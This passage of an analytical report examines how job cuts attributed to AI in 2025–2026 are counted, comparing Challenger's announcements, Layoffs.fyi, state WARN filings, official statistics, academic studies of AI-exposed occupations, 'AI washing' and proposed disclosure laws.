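| | October 2026 | November 2026 | January to November 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 43,994 | 75,321 | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
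| Cuts attributed to AI | 1,265 | 20,992 | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 3% | 28% | 5% | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts quadrupled in a year, partly because the total fell by 41%. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12% of the total. More than half of the fall was in government job cuts. The economics blog Econbrowser (2026) notes that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025 but few in 2026.

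A few large announcements can make up most of a month's AI-related job cuts. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) lists 15,341 such cuts in March, 38,579 in May and 14,029 in June. May alone accounted for over a quarter of the total for the year to November.

Procter & Gamble may account for most of November's jump. The Ohio maker of household goods announced that month that it wanted 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both increases and could account for most of the AI count too. If so, the November figure consists largely of jobs that will disappear over four years, some through retirement. CME Group warns that Challenger's count does not separate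 cuts planned soon from those planned years away, or layoffs from jobs that employers leave empty.

Its main fault is that it records employers' explanations for job cuts, which nobody checks. The AI category also mixes different causes. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told CBS News in the spring that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". The category can therefore include both companies that cut staff to pay for data centres and companies whose software now does the work.

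### Trackers, state filings and official statistics

Journalists often track layoffs at technology companies using Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, which the start-up founder Roger Lee has run since 2020. Lee collects company and press reports and invites readers to send in missing layoffs. Ward (2026) reports in *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000* that Lee found a link to AI in 33% of the layoffs the tracker recorded in 2026, up from 1% in 2024.

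That percentage counts every announcement equally, whatever its size. If one company cuts 9,000 jobs and mentions AI, and two others cut 500 each without mentioning it, a third of the announcements and 90% of the jobs are linked to AI. If only one of the smaller companies mentions AI instead, the share of announcements is still a third, but the share of jobs is 5%.

The main fault of Layoffs.fyi is that it can link a layoff to AI on a journalist's opinion alone. HubSpot's job cuts show how hard it can be to decide whether such a link exists. In October the software company described a strategic shift involving AI, but its chief executive said that efficiency gains from AI had not driven the cuts. Lee has cautioned that an AI label, even on the largest cases, doesn't establish that AI took over the dismissed employees' tasks.

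Industry totals also vary because trackers cover different companies and countries. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) put the number of affected workers at 196,000 by 23 October. The business data company Crunchbase counted at least 94,046 in the United States from January to August, while Challenger's figure for technology companies was 178,450 by the end of November.

State WARN filings give firmer numbers because employers must submit them by law. *4,993 workers in 50 layoff notices* (2026), a tally by the newsletter Layoff Desk for 10 to 23 November, includes 626 workers at one AstraZeneca site in Delaware and 517 in ten notices from Qualcomm in California. Their main fault is that the filings omit layoffs below the legal thresholds, and most contain little information about the cause.

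New York is an exception. Since March 2025 its form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and those that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed notices by early 2026, and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

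National Law Review offers two explanations for that result. Either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and employers did not report it. The filings don't show which is correct. In January 2026, employers across the country attributed only 7% of job cuts to AI, and most of the year's cuts that they attributed to AI came later. The zero in New York is therefore weak evidence about the months in which employers began to cite AI often.

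Official statistics cover the whole economy, including layoffs that no company announces. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment was 4%. It had been 4.1% in October. Jobs and unemployment can fall together because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by surveying employers and measures unemployment by surveying households, and because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

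The bureau's monthly survey of hiring, resignations and layoffs, known as JOLTS, recorded about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025. At that rate, the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 11 months of 2026 would be less than 1% of all layoffs, even if all of them took place in that period. But JOLTS doesn't record why employers laid people off, so it can't show how many of the rest involved AI.

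### How each source would record Amazon's October round

Amazon did not name AI as a cause of the October cut in Stores, did not publish a total, and gave at least some staff long paid notice periods. Each choice affects a different count of job losses.

| Source | Jobs it would record | When | AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | an estimate below 1,000, if it used Reuters' figure | October | no, since Amazon did not say so |
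| Layoffs.fyi | an estimate from press reports | October | only if the tracker accepted a journalist's link |
| Washington State filing | 95 | November | no |
| New York State filing | none, unless enough people worked there | on filing | only if Amazon ticked the box |
| Official statistics | US staff who leave the payroll | mostly December and January | cause not recorded |

New York requires employers to give notice when they lay off 250 full-time employees, or 25 who make up at least a third of a site's workforce, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025). A few hundred job cuts across at least three countries would probably meet neither threshold in New York.

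Challenger's count is the measure most sensitive to how Amazon explained the cuts. The Washington filing suggests the round involved about 690 jobs. If that is right and Amazon had blamed AI, October's AI total could have risen by more than half, from 1,265 to 1,955, even though the cuts themselves would have been the same.

The jobs in the Washington filing end between 7 December and 25 January, so they can't be part of November's loss of 6,000. Whether they appear as layoffs in the official figures would depend on what the employees did next. An employee who found another post at Amazon would not appear as a layoff, and one who left early for a new employer could appear as a resignation.

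### Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI

Economists can compare occupations instead of relying on employers' explanations. They estimate how many of each occupation's tasks AI can do, which they call its exposure, and check whether employment falls more in highly exposed occupations.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured exposure to AI partly by what people used the company's Claude models for, giving more weight to uses in which the model did a task by itself. Programmers and customer service representatives were among the most exposed. Using the government's household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. However, people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant.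 Anthropic sells the technology, and Claude's users are not typical of all workers, but the household survey is independent of the company.

In January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported that young workers' employment had fallen in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because fewer of them were finding jobs rather than because more were losing them. Layoff counts miss this kind of decline, because a company that cuts its graduate recruitment from 200 a year to 100 has no layoffs to announce or report.

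Both studies followed up a much larger one from Stanford University, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's payroll records for millions of US workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and July 2025. There was no similar fall for older workers in the same occupations.

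The researchers got the 13% figure by comparing groups of workers inside the same company at the same time. If a company with falling sales cuts its young programmers and its young maintenance staff by 10% each, the comparison shows no effect, because the falling sales hit both groups. If it instead cuts the programmers by 15% and the maintenance staff by 2%, the 13-percentage-point difference needs another explanation.

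AI is one possible cause, but the comparison can't rule out others that affect only some occupations. Technology companies hired unusually many junior programmers in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. The researchers found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies and computer occupations, which weakens this objection. Critics also pointed out that part of the decline began in 2022 and early 2023, when AI tools could hardly have replaced anyone. The researchers later replied that, after they accounted for conditions at each company, the decline became clear only in 2024. That timing fits an AI explanation better than the timing in their original graphs.

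Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a compatible result in different data, covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as adopting AI if it advertised jobs for people to integrate it. Junior employment at those companies fell by nearly 8% within six quarters relative to other companies, mostly through slower hiring, while senior employment did not fall. However, companies that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in many ways, and a company that is already reorganising could both seek AI specialists and hire fewer junior workers.

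The Budget Lab at Yale University found much less when it examined the whole labour market. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. Its index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If an economy goes from 60% office workers and 40% nurses to 55% and 45%, the index is 5%.

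In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the US occupational mix changed about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of that change began before ChatGPT. The Budget Lab's updates into early 2026 found the same stability. But the index can miss losses among young workers. If an occupation makes up 1% of employment and workers under 26 hold a tenth of its jobs, a 16% fall in their employment removes 0.016% of all jobs, which is too small a change for a monthly household survey to detect. The Yale and Stanford results can therefore both be right.

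A Danish study is harder to reconcile with Stanford's. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared changes among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with changes among those whose employers did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

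Saving an hour a week is too little to make many jobs unnecessary, so the result is plausible for the tools Danish workers had in 2023 and 2024, which were mostly chatbots that answered questions. Amazon's engineers now use agents that write and test whole features, so the study provides little evidence about the job cuts of late 2026. The comparison would also miss job losses that spread beyond the employer, for example if companies that use AI took customers from companies that don't.

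There is little evidence up to early 2026 that AI is causing mass unemployment, and later American research has shifted the debate to young people's first jobs. This makes hiring data more important for Amazon, which publishes nothing about the graduates it didn't recruit. They may be a larger part of AI's effect than the junior developers in its layoff filings.

### AI washing and cuts made in advance

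AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when other causes explain them. In January 2026 the forecasting company Oxford Economics argued that some companies did this to present ordinary cost-cutting as progress. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, as saying that companies blamed AI in the headlines of their announcements but often wrote only "we expect that AI will cover this work" in the text. Cappelli thought companies wrote this because investors liked to hear it.

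Executives have partly confirmed that account. Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 for the *Harvard Business Review* article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). They asked separately about cuts made in anticipation of AI and cuts made after it was introduced.

| Change at the executive's organisation | Share of executives |
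|---|---|
| Small or moderate job cuts in expectation of AI | 39% |
| Large job cuts in expectation of AI | 21% |
| Less hiring in expectation of AI | 29% |
| Large job cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

Large cuts were about ten times as common in expectation of AI as in response to it. AI is still a cause of a cut when managers sincerely expect it to do the work, even if it later disappoints, so these anticipatory cuts are not all AI washing. That label fits better when a company had already decided on the cut for another reason. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the job-search company Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. Resume.org sells services to job seekers and did not use a random sample, so the survey is weak evidence of how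 common the practice is, but it shows that some managers admit to it.

A more representative survey found much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, chosen to reflect companies of different sizes and industries. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

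More than 80% of companies could hardly report no effect from AI if 60% had already cut jobs in expectation of it. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this conflict. *Firm Data* included many small and medium-sized companies, while business magazines tend to reach executives at large companies that have invested in AI. When asked about AI's past effects, executives may also have left out cuts based on expectations. Amazon is more like the large companies, and Jassy's June 2025 forecast was public well before the first large round of cuts. Cuts in anticipation of AI are therefore more plausible at Amazon than the larger survey's average suggests.

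Companies can also cut jobs at the height of the AI boom without citing AI. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, announced 1,700 job cuts after its sales had grown by 16% (Fortune, 2026). Its finance chief blamed inefficient layers, much as Amazon had. Employers may therefore understate AI's role in job cuts as well as exaggerate it (AI washing), and those worried about bad publicity have a reason to understate it.

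### Productivity and labour's share of income

Oxford Economics also argued that if companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per hour should be growing faster. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so growth showed no sign of speeding up.

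However, national productivity figures are too coarse to test claims about a few hundred thousand jobs. The 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI equal about 0.1% of US jobs. If AI did all of those people's work and output stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 0.1%, well within the size of normal revisions to the data. The productivity figures are good evidence that AI has not replaced several per cent of the workforce in a year, but none of the counts would support a claim nearly that large.

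The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, also called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. AI was therefore adding to the economy mainly through spending on its equipment, and the gains from its use were much less certain. Similarly, Amazon's accounts clearly show its capital spending but not how much labour AI has saved.

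Workers' share of national income is more worrying. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Their share for the full year was on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

AI could lower labour's share of income without any layoffs. If a company's income rises from $100 to $110 because it rents out more data centres, and its payroll stays at $50, labour's share falls from 50% to about 45%. The share also falls if higher prices or weaker unions raise profits. A falling share could therefore reflect AI replacing workers, or an investment boom in an industry that employs few people. To tell these apart, economists would need to check whether the share falls more within companies that use AI heavily than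 within similar ones that don't.

### Proposals to make employers report AI's role

Several American lawmakers want to require employers to disclose job cuts tied to AI, because employers' announcements are unreliable and official surveys don't ask about causes. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counted three states with such rules in early December. The table covers two existing rules and three bills.

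| Measure | Latest known status | What employers report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice form | in use since March 2025 | whether automation contributed, and which technology |
| California's Senate Bill 951 | signed on 30 September 2026 | extra details if AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor on 4 September | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year |
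| New York's Senate Bill 8928 | introduced in January 2026 | AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | introduced in November 2025 | layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining due to AI, every quarter |

California's law does not change how large a layoff must be to require a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so a company that cuts jobs in small groups can still avoid giving notice. New York's AI Labor Information Act would reach further, covering businesses with more than 50 employees whether or not they had laid anyone off, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors spent the summer urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, and it was still on her desk in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce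 legislation* (2026). The federal bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The wording of the question affects what the answers can show. On New York's form, employers report whether automation "contributed" to a layoff, whereas California's law applies when AI caused one. If a manager in Stores gives up two developer jobs because better tools are coming, AI contributed to that decision, but Amazon could reasonably answer that a new team structure caused it. A question about whether the tool was already doing the work on the day of the notice would be easier to answer and check. It would also separate jobs AI has replaced from jobs cut because employers expect AI to replace them, which Challenger counts in one category.

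Employers would still be judging their own motives, and New York's unticked boxes show that a yes-or-no question may reveal little. Records of later hiring would be a better check. If a company says AI has taken over the work of 100 support staff and then hires 80 people for similar work in another country, its answer was wrong or the tool has failed. New York's annual reports and the federal bill could provide some of this information, because both cover hiring as well as layoffs.

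Reports on unfilled jobs would also help researchers examine the finding that young people are struggling to enter occupations exposed to AI. These reports would be less reliable than counts of dismissals because, although an employer can list a vacancy it withdrew, it can't easily list the junior jobs that managers would have requested if AI tools were less capable.
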